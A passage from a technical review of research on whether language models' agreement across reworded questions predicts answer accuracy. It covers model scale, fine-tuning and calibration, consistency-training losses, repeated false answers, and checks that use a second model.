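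They scored agreement by cosine similarity, as in the PopQA-TP study, and called the result semantic coherence. They asked for answers of one to ten words and told the models never to reply "Unknown", so abstentions should not inflate the scores.

Campese and Lauriola report that coherence had a correlation of 0.393 with accuracy and 0.420 with model size across all languages. In English, the correlations were 0.644 with accuracy and 0.486 with size. They conclude that size seems to predict coherence better than accuracy does, but in English, accuracy had the higher correlation. With only 11 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the English correlation with accuracy does. The scores in their main table also give lower correlations between coherence and accuracy, about 0.26 across all languages and 0.55 in English.

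| Model | Accuracy, all languages | Coherence, all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Phi4 3.8B | 26.0 | 41.7 |
| Phi4 14B | 27.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3 80B | 35.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.3 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 28.9 | 38.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 21.5 | 45.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 31.5 | 51.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.9 | 49.9 |

The more accurate model is also the more coherent one in 7 of the 9 pairs from the same family (78%), but in only 28 of the 46 pairs from different families (61%). In English, the counts are 8 of 9 and 34 of 46. Nine pairs are too few to establish a difference, especially since six of them are pairs of Qwen3 models, but a difference in this direction is plausible. Developers choose how their models phrase answers and how readily they guess, and these choices can raise or lower coherence without affecting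 accuracy. If these effects are similar throughout a family, they largely cancel out in comparisons between its members.

Ranking the models in the table by coherence would not order them by accuracy. Apertus 8B is the least accurate but is more coherent than DeepSeek-R1, which answers 28.9% of questions correctly. Apertus 70B is the most coherent, although Qwen3 235B is almost ten points more accurate.

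Even within a model family, the change in coherence poorly predicts how much accuracy changes. Between the two GPT-OSS models, coherence rises by 8.6 points and accuracy by only 0.7. Between the two Apertus models, coherence rises by 6.2 points and accuracy by 10. In the Qwen3 series, coherence falls by 3 points between the 80-billion and 235-billion models, while accuracy rises by 6. Campese and Lauriola suggest that the largest model varies its phrasing more, which would lower the cosine similarity between its answers even if they meant the same thing.

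The Qwen3 accuracies need some caution. The 4-billion-parameter model scores 31.6% in the main table, which uses three of the nine rewordings in each language, and 10.3% in a second table, which covers all nine. These cannot both be simple averages over the same answers, because the average for all nine would be at least 10.5% even if every answer to the other six were wrong. Coherence peaks at 80 billion parameters in both tables, so that result doesn't depend on which table is used.

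Consistency also failed to predict which model families were more accurate on medical questions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) varied prompt style and found no clear positive correlation between consistency and accuracy. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on every dataset, scoring 0.845 to 0.888, but had the lowest accuracy, at 33.0% to 43.5%. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, scoring 0.774 to 0.807, but answered 49.0% to 65.0% of questions correctly.

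### Evidence from newer models

Qwen3 235B is the largest model with a published size in these comparisons of paraphrase agreement with accuracy. Faghih and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Most research on models released since then has not measured this link.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked both models 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, each in its original form and five rewordings. Both models' answers were highly consistent overall, but the researchers did not grade them for accuracy, so the results cannot show whether the more consistent answers were more often right.

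*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by adding irrelevant text to the prompt without changing the question. To check whether the changes in performance were random, it split the results in half and compared the changes on each question. On SimpleQA, the correlation between halves was 0.40 for GPT-5.5 and 0.90 for Mistral-Large-3. At least part of the instability therefore recurs on the same questions, and irrelevant text still affects newer models.

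*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options in multiple-choice tests. Averaging over several rewordings reduced Nemotron-3-120B's gap between English and Spanish accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 4.0 to 2.7 points, so phrasing still affected scores at 120 billion parameters.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. Models varied widely in their sensitivity to reworded instructions, and the latest ones generally improved modestly. The paper scores consistency separately from robustness to rewording, and found that as models grew, consistency often fell while robustness generally improved. Different kinds of stability may therefore change differently with model size.

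### From a model's average to a single answer

A correlation across models compares averages, so a user cannot tell from it whether a particular consistent answer is right. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in their original wording and is consistent across paraphrases on 75% of all questions. Of every 100 questions, 25 have inconsistent answers, and any number of those may be right in the original wording. Between 35 and 60 of the 75 consistent answers are then right, an accuracy of 47% to 80%. Two models with the same averages could be at opposite ends of that range, and finding where each one falls would require grades for individual questions.

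The possible range of accuracy among consistent answers is narrower for a stronger model. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly and 90% consistently, between 83% and 94% of its consistent answers are right. Even in the best case, a consistent answer is only nine percentage points more likely to be right than the model's average answer. Larger models also make some errors consistently, which keeps them below that best case.

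The TruthfulQA results for Qwen 3 give a rough idea of how the link for single answers changes with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest model had mixed grades across wordings on 58.6% of the questions it originally got right and 53.1% of the others. Using uniform grades to predict that the original answer was right would give an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. For the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning, the figures were 31.6% and 40.7%, for an AUROC of 0.55. With reasoning, the same model's figures were 14.2% and 50.0%, for an AUROC of 0.68.

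Stability therefore went from useless to moderately informative, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The last figure includes only about 50 questions that the model did not get right. Comparing grades also misses changes from one wrong answer to another and counts repeated abstentions as stable, and the smallest model declined to answer half of the questions. Reasoning did not help that model, which had an AUROC of 0.44 with it, so reasoning alone cannot explain the improvement at 32 billion parameters.

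## What fine-tuning does to the link

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. It can teach the model a task, make it follow instructions and suit human preferences, or train it directly to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. Agreement and accuracy rise together in some of these cases and diverge in others.

### Training on a task

Srikanth and colleagues compared the effects of pretraining, in which a model learns from general text, with those of fine-tuning. They tested RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model similar to BERT, on reasoning problems with two possible labels. With two labels, P_C (the chance that the answers to two wordings of a problem are both right or both wrong) equals the chance that the two answers match.

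To study pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned five versions of RoBERTa on the same examples. The versions had been pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy and P_C both rose with every increase in pretraining text. The share of variance due to wording fell quickly up to 100 million tokens and then hardly changed, so beyond that point P_C rose about as much as the higher accuracy alone would predict. The version with the least pretraining also had fewer parameters, 45 million against 125 million, which may explain part of the early improvement.

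The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the examples in three datasets, the largest of which has 75,200 examples. Fine-tuning had a different effect here, as more examples raised accuracy but lowered P_C. With 5% of the data or less, the model gave the same label to every problem, so it was almost perfectly consistent and about 50% accurate. P_C therefore started high because the model's answers did not depend on the problem, like those of the weak multiple-choice models that seem to ignore the question.

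In the study's main tests, RoBERTa-large models had accuracies of 84.6%, 77.9% and 87.8% on the three datasets, with P_C at 0.901, 0.871 and 0.919. Wording accounts for about 38% of the variance in correctness on each dataset. It would account for 0% in a model that always gives the same label, so an evaluator who used even this fairer measure without checking accuracy would prefer the useless model.

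Srikanth and colleagues suggest that P_C might rise again with even more task data, or if the training examples included paraphrases. They also trained a single RoBERTa model on all three datasets together, which showed no sign of a rise from more data. Its P_C was 0.3 to 4.2 points lower than that of the separate models on every dataset. Open factual questions have no single label that a barely trained model can give every time, so task training may not lower agreement in the same way.

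### Training on instructions and preferences

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it on example requests and replies, and often by rewarding replies that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct. This training may concentrate probability on one answer, which would raise agreement without adding knowledge.

A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose a model faces many questions with two plausible answers, and the more likely answer is right 60% of the time. Pretraining uses cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true answer. The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives the more likely answer a probability of 60%, and it rises to 1.85 at 99%. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is highest, at 0.60, when it always gives the more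 likely answer, and falls to 0.52 when it samples the two answers 60% and 40% of the time.

Training on the reward therefore raises the match rate between two samples from 52% to 100%. It also raises the accuracy of a sampled answer from 52% to 60%. The model has learned nothing new about which answers are true, so a rise in both measures does not prove that a model has gained knowledge.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that pretraining should remove gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy where the correction is easy to learn. For example, a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by reducing its confidence. The paper compares three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring confidence as the share of 50 samples that gave the most common answer. The base model and a version with supervised instruction tuning, which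 uses the same loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This matches the theory's prediction, but the evidence comes from a single line of models.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) provides more evidence by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on multiple-choice questions. It measures how widely each model spreads its probability over the options, using a scaled entropy that is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely. Each cell of the table below gives the base model's result first.

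| Model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 / 81.6 | 0.235 / 0.127 | 6.9 / 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 / 71.7 | 0.430 / 0.131 | 4.4 / 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 / 82.5 | 0.268 / 0.076 | 1.6 / 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 / 83.4 | 0.215 / 0.117 | 8.4 / 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 / 59.7 | 0.680 / 0.328 | 1.2 / 22.3 |
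| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 / 69.2 | 0.736 / 0.268 | 5.1 / 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 / 82.2 | 0.188 / 0.173 | 8.0 / 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 / 68.4 | 0.608 / 0.457 | 0.5 / 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 / 75.9 | 0.362 / 0.216 | 7.7 / 11.5 |

The MMLU results for Qwen and Mistral fit the concern, since entropy fell by more than half while accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy rose significantly in four of the nine comparisons and fell significantly in only one, so Proskurina and colleagues are too sweeping when they conclude that tuning raised confidence without a corresponding improvement in accuracy. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by almost 12 points, though its calibration error also rose, so its confidence increased by more than its accuracy did.

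*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports the same pattern on MMLU for six pairs of base and tuned models, one of which (Llama-3.1-8B) is also in the table above. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added only another 2.7 points of calibration error, so the training caused most of the change. The increase in calibration error varied widely, from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 points for Gemma 3 4B, while accuracy rose by 5 and 7 points respectively.

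These three studies measured probabilities or repeated samples for one wording of each question, so they bear more directly on resampling consistency than on paraphrase consistency. Tuning can affect the two differently. If it doubled every log-odds, a 60% answer would become a 69% answer, and random samples would match more often. But the most likely answer to each wording would stay the same, so agreement among greedy answers would not change. Paraphrasing could then still reveal uncertainty that resampling no longer showed. Tuning can also change which answer is most likely, and only a test with paraphrases would show the combined effect.

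After tuning, matching explanations may also be weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because they are less independent of one another. Proskurina and colleagues sampled five written explanations for each answer and found that the wording overlapped more after tuning in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, the overlap also rose among questions where the tuned and untuned models chose the same option and their explanations were equally long.

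Rewarding right answers doesn't always weaken the link. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They measured how well agreement among 16 samples predicted accuracy on four question sets. With a reward for correctness alone, the average AUROC went from 0.747 to 0.767 for Llama, from 0.788 to 0.782 for Qwen and from 0.743 to 0.748 for Mistral. The models were already instruction-tuned, so some of the concentration may have happened before this training.

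### Training on agreement

Elazar and colleagues tried to make BERT-base more consistent by adding a term to its training loss. The model reads every ParaRel wording of a fact and gives each permitted answer a probability. The added term measures how far apart these probabilities are for each pair of wordings, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Q‖R) = Σ Q ln(Q/R), which is 0 if the distributions Q and R are identical. The result depends on which distribution comes first, so the researchers add both directions:

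L_c = Σ [D(Q_n‖Q_m) + D(Q_m‖Q_n)], summed over all pairs of wordings n and m

L = λL_c + L_MLM

L_MLM is the ordinary loss for filling in blanks, and λ sets the weight of the agreement term. Comparing only the top answers would be simpler but would give the training algorithm no gradient to follow, because a top answer changes abruptly.

Suppose one wording of the question about Anne Redpath's death gives London a probability of 0.7 and Edinburgh 0.3, while another gives London 0.4 and Edinburgh 0.6. The two divergences are 0.184 and 0.192, so this pair adds 0.376 to L_c. The term does not depend on the true answer, so it falls to 0 whether both wordings give London 0.55 or both give Edinburgh 0.55.

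The researchers trained BERT-base on three relations and tested it on 25 others. They also tried each part of the loss without the other.

| Version | Consistency | Accuracy | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-base | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Both terms | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Fill-in-the-blank term only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Agreement term only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
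| Always the relation's most common answer | 100% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

When Elazar and colleagues trained a model with both the fill-in-the-blank and agreement loss terms, consistency and accuracy both rose, including on relations outside the training set. However, the fill-in-the-blank term alone produced nearly half of the gain in consistency and most of the gain in accuracy. The agreement term alone made the model far more consistent, but less accurate than the baseline that ignores the subject. After further training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the more consistent model did no better on paraphrased questions than ordinary BERT-base.

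In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) used written reasoning instead of an added loss. The training examples pair a question with a paraphrase, and the instructions tell the model to restate the question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option is still correct before answering. The benchmark, also called RoParQ, has 10,274 multiple-choice questions, each with one rewording by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

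Choi measures a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question, then calculates the standard deviation of those accuracies. The model's score, XParaCon, is −log₂ of the average standard deviation over all questions, so a rise of 1 means the average has halved. The last column converts the scores back to average standard deviations. Each cell gives the result before fine-tuning, then the result after.

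| Model and subset | Accuracy (%) | XParaCon | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1 / 79.8 | 2.186 / 2.629 | 0.220 / 0.162 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8 / 68.5 | 1.924 / 2.316 | 0.264 / 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7 / 73.5 | 2.663 / 2.854 | 0.158 / 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4 / 40.5 | 2.728 / 2.617 | 0.151 / 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2 / 82.1 | 2.848 / 2.920 | 0.139 / 0.132 |
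| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2 / 95.1 | 4.489 / 4.856 | 0.045 / 0.035 |

Accuracy and stability both improved in four of the six comparisons. In mathematics, Llama became more stable but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while Mistral gained 6.1 points but became less stable. A question that a model gets wrong under every wording has a spread of 0, so it counts as perfectly stable under XParaCon. Llama's higher stability score in mathematics could therefore come partly from questions it now always gets wrong.

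Choi's selection of questions may also exaggerate Llama's improvement. A question entered the benchmark only if Llama-3.1-8B was reliably right on one or two of its three wordings. Almost any later change to the model would make it look more stable on questions chosen because it was unstable on them. Qwen and Mistral are better tests, and their gains on general knowledge were smaller than Llama's. The comparison with the original models also does not separate the effect of the paraphrase check from that of ordinary training on similar questions.

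### Why agreement loses value as a target

Training a model to agree with itself can remove the disagreement that would have revealed its errors. The model in the earlier example had 400 consistently right answers, 100 consistently wrong ones and 500 unstable ones, of which 200 were right in the original wording. If training made it settle on its original answer to some of the unstable questions, with the same proportion of right to wrong, three in five of these newly consistent answers would be wrong.

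| Unstable questions that settle | Questions with full agreement | Accuracy on those questions | AUROC of full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 80% | 0.71 |
| Half | 750 | 67% | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 0.50 |

Overall accuracy stays at 60% throughout. Agreement becomes perfect in the last row, and it no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Agreement can stop predicting accuracy even if the training makes the model more accurate. If the model settled on the true answer for 300 of the 500 unstable questions instead of 200, its accuracy would rise to 70%. Every question would still have full agreement, so the AUROC would still be 0.50, and users could no longer use agreement to decide which answers to check.

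Developers can avoid this if they have reference answers for the training questions. Yu and colleagues tested a reward that favors agreement only among right answers. For each question, the model gives eight answers. A right answer earns the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree with it. If five answers are right and the other three all name London, each London answer earns 5/7. If the three wrong answers name different cities, each earns 1.

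Training with this reward alone reduced Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA to about 3%, because a model can earn nearly the full reward by giving eight different wrong answers. Combined with the reward for correctness, it raised the average AUROC to 0.834 for Llama, 0.868 for Qwen and 0.805 for Mistral, with gains on all three question sets that were not used for training. However, the combination led to lower accuracy on HotpotQA than the correctness reward alone. Llama reached 27.0% with both rewards and 30.8% with the correctness reward alone, up from 18.8% before training. These results are for resampled answers, so the benefit for paraphrases still needs testing.

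### Measuring the link again

An evaluator who has fitted a relation between agreement and accuracy must measure it again after any fine-tuning, even if overall accuracy has not changed. The test needs labelled questions from outside the training data, and both versions of the model must be tested with the same wordings and matching rule. The test can be small. With 200 fully consistent answers from each version, a drop in the accuracy of those answers from 80% to 67% would be about three times the standard error of the difference.

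If the fine-tuning used paraphrases, some of the test wordings should come from a different source, since the model may have learned to answer consistently only across the kind of rewording it saw in training. The same applies when a provider updates a hosted model, because users may not know whether the new version was trained for consistency.

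## Where consistent but false answers occur

Comparing a model's answers across paraphrases misses an error if the model repeats it each time. The number of missed errors therefore depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes, and on which questions it does so.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated mistakes in five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. They used science questions from SciQ and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. An entailment model then compared the 16 answers in both directions. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, the researchers called the error consistent. They called all other errors inconsistent. They excluded refusals, so repeated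 refusals do not inflate the count.

Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew. Consistent errors stayed at about the same number or rose slightly.

A low temperature makes 15 matching samples easier to get, so they don't show that the model is nearly certain. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that gives a false answer a probability of 80% and the true one 20% would produce the false answer in 94% of samples, and all 15 samples would be false about 40% of the time. The model may therefore have been quite uncertain in some of the cases counted as errors, and a higher temperature or a new wording could reveal this.

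### Why agreement misses these errors

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. In its simplest form it is −Σp ln p, where p is the share of samples with each meaning. Ten matching answers score 0, a nine-to-one split scores 0.33, and an even split between two meanings scores 0.69. A high score marks an answer as doubtful.

Tan and colleagues tested this score and several other methods on two sets of answers from each model. The two sets had the same number of right answers and the same number of errors, but the errors were all consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

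| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.46 is largely due to how the researchers selected the errors. They chose answers whose samples all had the same meaning, so these errors should have an entropy of about 0. Correct answers can match that entropy but not go below it, which keeps the AUROC at or below 0.5. Semantic entropy scored below 0.5 in six of the eight model-dataset combinations. The other two results were 0.52 and 0.54, possibly because the method drew its own ten samples.

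The other methods do not count matching answers, so their drops in performance are more informative. The score for token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63, which suggests that the model was nearly as confident in its consistent errors as in its right answers. The best results came from probes, small neural networks trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

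*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls repeated errors "stubborn hallucinations" and argues that methods based on static internal representations also fail on them. Tan and colleagues' results support a weaker claim. Across four models and two datasets, probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different datasets.

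### A larger share of fewer errors

Larger models tend to be more consistent, and Wu and colleagues found that their neutral-sentence score generally predicted accuracy better in the larger Llama and Mistral models. The number of consistent errors can still stay the same as models get larger. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. The smaller one makes 400 errors and the larger one makes 220, but each makes 100 consistent errors.

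| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, answers agree | 400 | 720 |
| Right, answers vary | 200 | 60 |
| Wrong, answers agree | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong, answers vary | 300 | 120 |
| Accuracy where answers agree | 80% | 88% |
| Share of errors that agreement misses | 25% | 45% |
| AUROC of full agreement | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Both models give 100 consistent but wrong answers, but the larger model gives more consistent correct ones, so a consistent answer from it is more likely to be right. However, 45% of the larger model's errors are consistent and so go undetected, compared with 25% of the smaller model's. If someone checked every answer that varied and corrected the wrong ones, both models would be left with the same 100 errors, but the larger model would require checking only 180 answers instead of 500.

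The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by their shares. With the semantic entropy figures for Llama-3.1-8B, raising the share of errors that are consistent from 25% to 45% would lower the overall AUROC from 0.78 to 0.69 if nothing else changed. In the example, the share of right answers that are consistent also rises, from 67% to 92%, which slightly more than offsets this drop. An evaluator who reports only an AUROC could therefore miss the growing share of undetectable errors.

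### Whether repeated errors survive rewording

Tan and colleagues resampled a single wording of each question, so some of the errors they call consistent might disappear if the question were phrased differently. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that 3691 is not prime and gave 7 and 13 as divisors. When asked whether 3691 can be divided only by 1 and itself, it correctly answered yes.

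One method has the model write ten rewordings of a question, check that each keeps the meaning, and answer each one. It then compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair, rather than the answers alone, because "no" to one question can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is the share of new pairs that conflict with the original.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 500 questions about whether a number is prime and 500 about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Every number was prime, and no such senator existed. The researchers wrote a false answer to each question, then measured how often it was flagged by resampling, which asks the same question again, and by rewording, which asks paraphrases of it. Resampling flagged 48.2% of the false answers about primes and 29.6% of those about senators, because GPT-3.5 often repeated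 the false claim. Rewording flagged 93.2% and 97.0%, so it must have flagged at least about 87% of the false answers about primes that resampling missed, and at least about 96% of those about senators.

This is good evidence that a new wording can break a repeated error, but the questions were unusually favourable. They had yes-or-no answers, and the true answer never varied within a set. A model that tended to say yes to the reworded questions about primes would have done well without examining the number. Rewording was also less effective with GPT-4, flagging 91.1% of false answers about primes and only 61.6% of those about senators. (The paper describes this comparison as using balanced data, but its GPT-3.5 figures are identical to those for false answers alone.)

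Rewording's gain over resampling was smaller on open questions with GPT-3.5's own errors. The researchers labelled 250 answers from each of two datasets by hand. Rewording had an AUROC of 0.813 on HotpotQA and 0.772 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.742 and 0.705 for resampling. Rewording must therefore also have missed many of the errors that resampling missed.

In the earlier tests, adding rewording to resampling helped a great deal with Mistral-7B but little with Flan-UL2. Models evidently differ in how many of their repeated errors change when the question is reworded.

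*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if an equivalent wording corrects it and a "confabulation" if it recurs in every wording. It defines knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under any of the tested conditions.

Faghih and colleagues examined cases where a model failed on the original wording of a question. The table shows the share of those cases in which at least one wording produced a right answer, and the share in which "correct" was the most common grade across the wordings.

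| Model | SimpleQA, right at least once | SimpleQA, mostly right | TruthfulQA, right at least once | TruthfulQA, mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 7.2% | 44.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.8% | 2.4% | 43.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 3.6% | 39.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 5.0% | 0.7% | 36.3% | 11.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 3.8% | 0.5% | 33.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-4.1 gave no correct answer under any wording for about 80% of the questions it failed on SimpleQA and 55% of those it failed on TruthfulQA. These figures are upper limits on the share of consistent errors, because the failures include abstentions and the model may have given a different false answer each time. For GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, the figure was more than 90%, and abstentions had little effect on it because 95% of the model's failures were false answers.

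A single right answer is also weak evidence that the model knows the fact, because many TruthfulQA questions have only a few plausible answers and the model may have guessed. Faghih and colleagues argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely on an open question, which is reasonable when the answer is an exact date or an obscure name. But a model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of eight rewordings would be right at least once on 34% of questions.

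One right answer among many identical false ones does not lower agreement much. If eight of nine wordings produce the same false answer and one produces the true one, pairwise agreement is 0.78. To catch this error, an evaluator would have to treat any disagreement as a warning, which would also flag many right answers.

A direct test would reword the questions whose false answers persisted across 15 samples and count how many of those answers change. It would need an equal number of questions with consistently right answers as a control, since rewording can make those answers wrong too.

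### Questions that attract repeated errors

Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, though they don't establish the cause. Other studies offer evidence about a few kinds of question, but much of the explanation is still conjecture.

Common misconceptions are the most obvious place to look for consistent but false answers, because a model may have read the same false claim many times. This would fit the weak or negative link between consistency and accuracy that Raj and colleagues found for one small model on TruthfulQA. In newer models, however, rewording the question corrected failures on TruthfulQA more often than on SimpleQA, as the table above shows. Most of the original failures remained failures in the majority of wordings. It is unknown how many of them repeat one misconception, because Faghih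 and colleagues graded the answers without comparing their content.

To look for shared misconceptions, Wu and colleagues averaged each question's accuracy and consistency over 16 models. They called a question "biased" if its accuracy was below the median and its consistency above it. High school statistics had a significant cluster of these questions, which they attribute to systematic misconceptions, while SimpleQA consisted mostly of questions that models answered wrongly and inconsistently. But guesses spread evenly across the answers also count as consistent on their score, so the models may have been guessing on some of the "biased" statistics questions rather than sharing a misconception.

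Questions with few plausible answers may also produce consistent but false answers. In tests by Rabinovich and colleagues, answers to questions about religion had high consistency but low accuracy. Other categories with short lists of possible answers did not show this pattern. A short list makes it easier for a model to repeat an answer, but the answer will be consistently false only if the model also favours a wrong item on the list, for instance by naming the most common religion whatever the subject.

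PopQA-TP asks for the religion of people, ethnic groups, institutions such as Boston College, and even the Bourbon Restoration, a period of French history. These odd subjects could add to the problem, because a model may have little to go on except a general association with a country or culture. The grading could also contribute, since an answer counts as right only if it contains one of the reference answers. A model that always says "Christianity" would be marked wrong if the reference list contained only "Catholicism". Rabinovich and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

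A name or nationality in a question can lead a model to the same false guess however the question is worded. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides false answers into "Ghost" errors, which recur across samples, and "Flickering" errors, which vary. Its example of a Ghost error is a wrong answer to "What sport does Masahito Noto play?" A model that knows nothing about Noto could infer from the name that he is Japanese and pick a sport popular in Japan. Rewording the question would not change the guess, because the name appears in every version. One example cannot establish this explanation, but an evaluator could test it by inventing people with similar names and checking whether the model gives them the same sport.

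A model may also confuse an obscure entity with a better-known one. If a little-known painter shares a name with a famous footballer, the model might answer every question about the painter's birthplace with the footballer's. This is conjecture too, although Rabinovich and colleagues found that the popularity of a question's subject helped to predict accuracy. Adding a detail that fits only the painter, such as a date of birth, would show whether the model had confused the two, whereas an ordinary paraphrase would leave the confusion in place.

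Outdated facts must produce some consistent errors, though how many is unclear. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. A model whose training data ended in 2021 would probably answer "Nur-Sultan" to every wording of the question, because its data predates the second change. The same can happen with newer training data if most of the text about a subject was written before the fact changed.

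Finally, some consistent errors are correct answers that a faulty answer key marks as wrong. ParaRel's two entries for the SNES-CD name different makers, so a model that always answered "Sony" would be marked consistently wrong on one of them. If 2% of the keys in a 1,000-question benchmark are wrong, a model that consistently gives the correct answers to those 20 questions would appear to make 20 consistent errors, which would be a fifth of the 100 in the earlier example.

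Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern that Tan and colleagues found. A larger model is more likely to give the true answer when the key is wrong, so these apparent errors would increase with scale while real errors fell. The researchers compared 300 of the automatic grader's labels with human labels and found only one disagreement, but this check would not have revealed errors in the key if the human annotators relied on the same reference answers. Checking a sample of the consistent errors by hand against independent sources would show how much of the plateau is real.

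### Checking with a second model

If a false answer comes from quirks in one model's training, another model may not repeat it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a consistent error. They used this difference to improve their probes. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe is used to detect signs of an error in the second model's hidden states. The final score is (1 − λ) times the first probe's score plus λ times the second's, with λ chosen on labelled questions.

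For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The choice of second model also mattered. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe's 0.825 rose as follows:

| Second model | Weight on second model (λ) | AUROC of second probe alone | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
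| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The small models helped a little even though their probes were slightly worse than the original, so they must have supplied some independent information. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, which ignores the first model's probe. Much of the benefit from a large second model may therefore come from its greater knowledge, and an evaluator who can run it should consider using its answers instead of the first model's. The method also needs labelled training data and access to hidden states, so it does not work with closed models.

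Zhang and colleagues used a simpler check that needs only the second model's answers. They put the original question and its rewordings to Guanaco-33B, an open model, and compared the replies with GPT-3.5's answer. The check had a higher AUROC than rewording with GPT-3.5 alone on HotpotQA (0.880 against 0.813), but a lower one on Natural Questions (0.727 against 0.772). They found that the second model helped more where it was the more accurate of the two. On the senator questions, checking with Guanaco-33B caught only 45.6% of false answers, and checking with a smaller model, Falcon-7B, caught only 21.0%, because both models often declined to answer.

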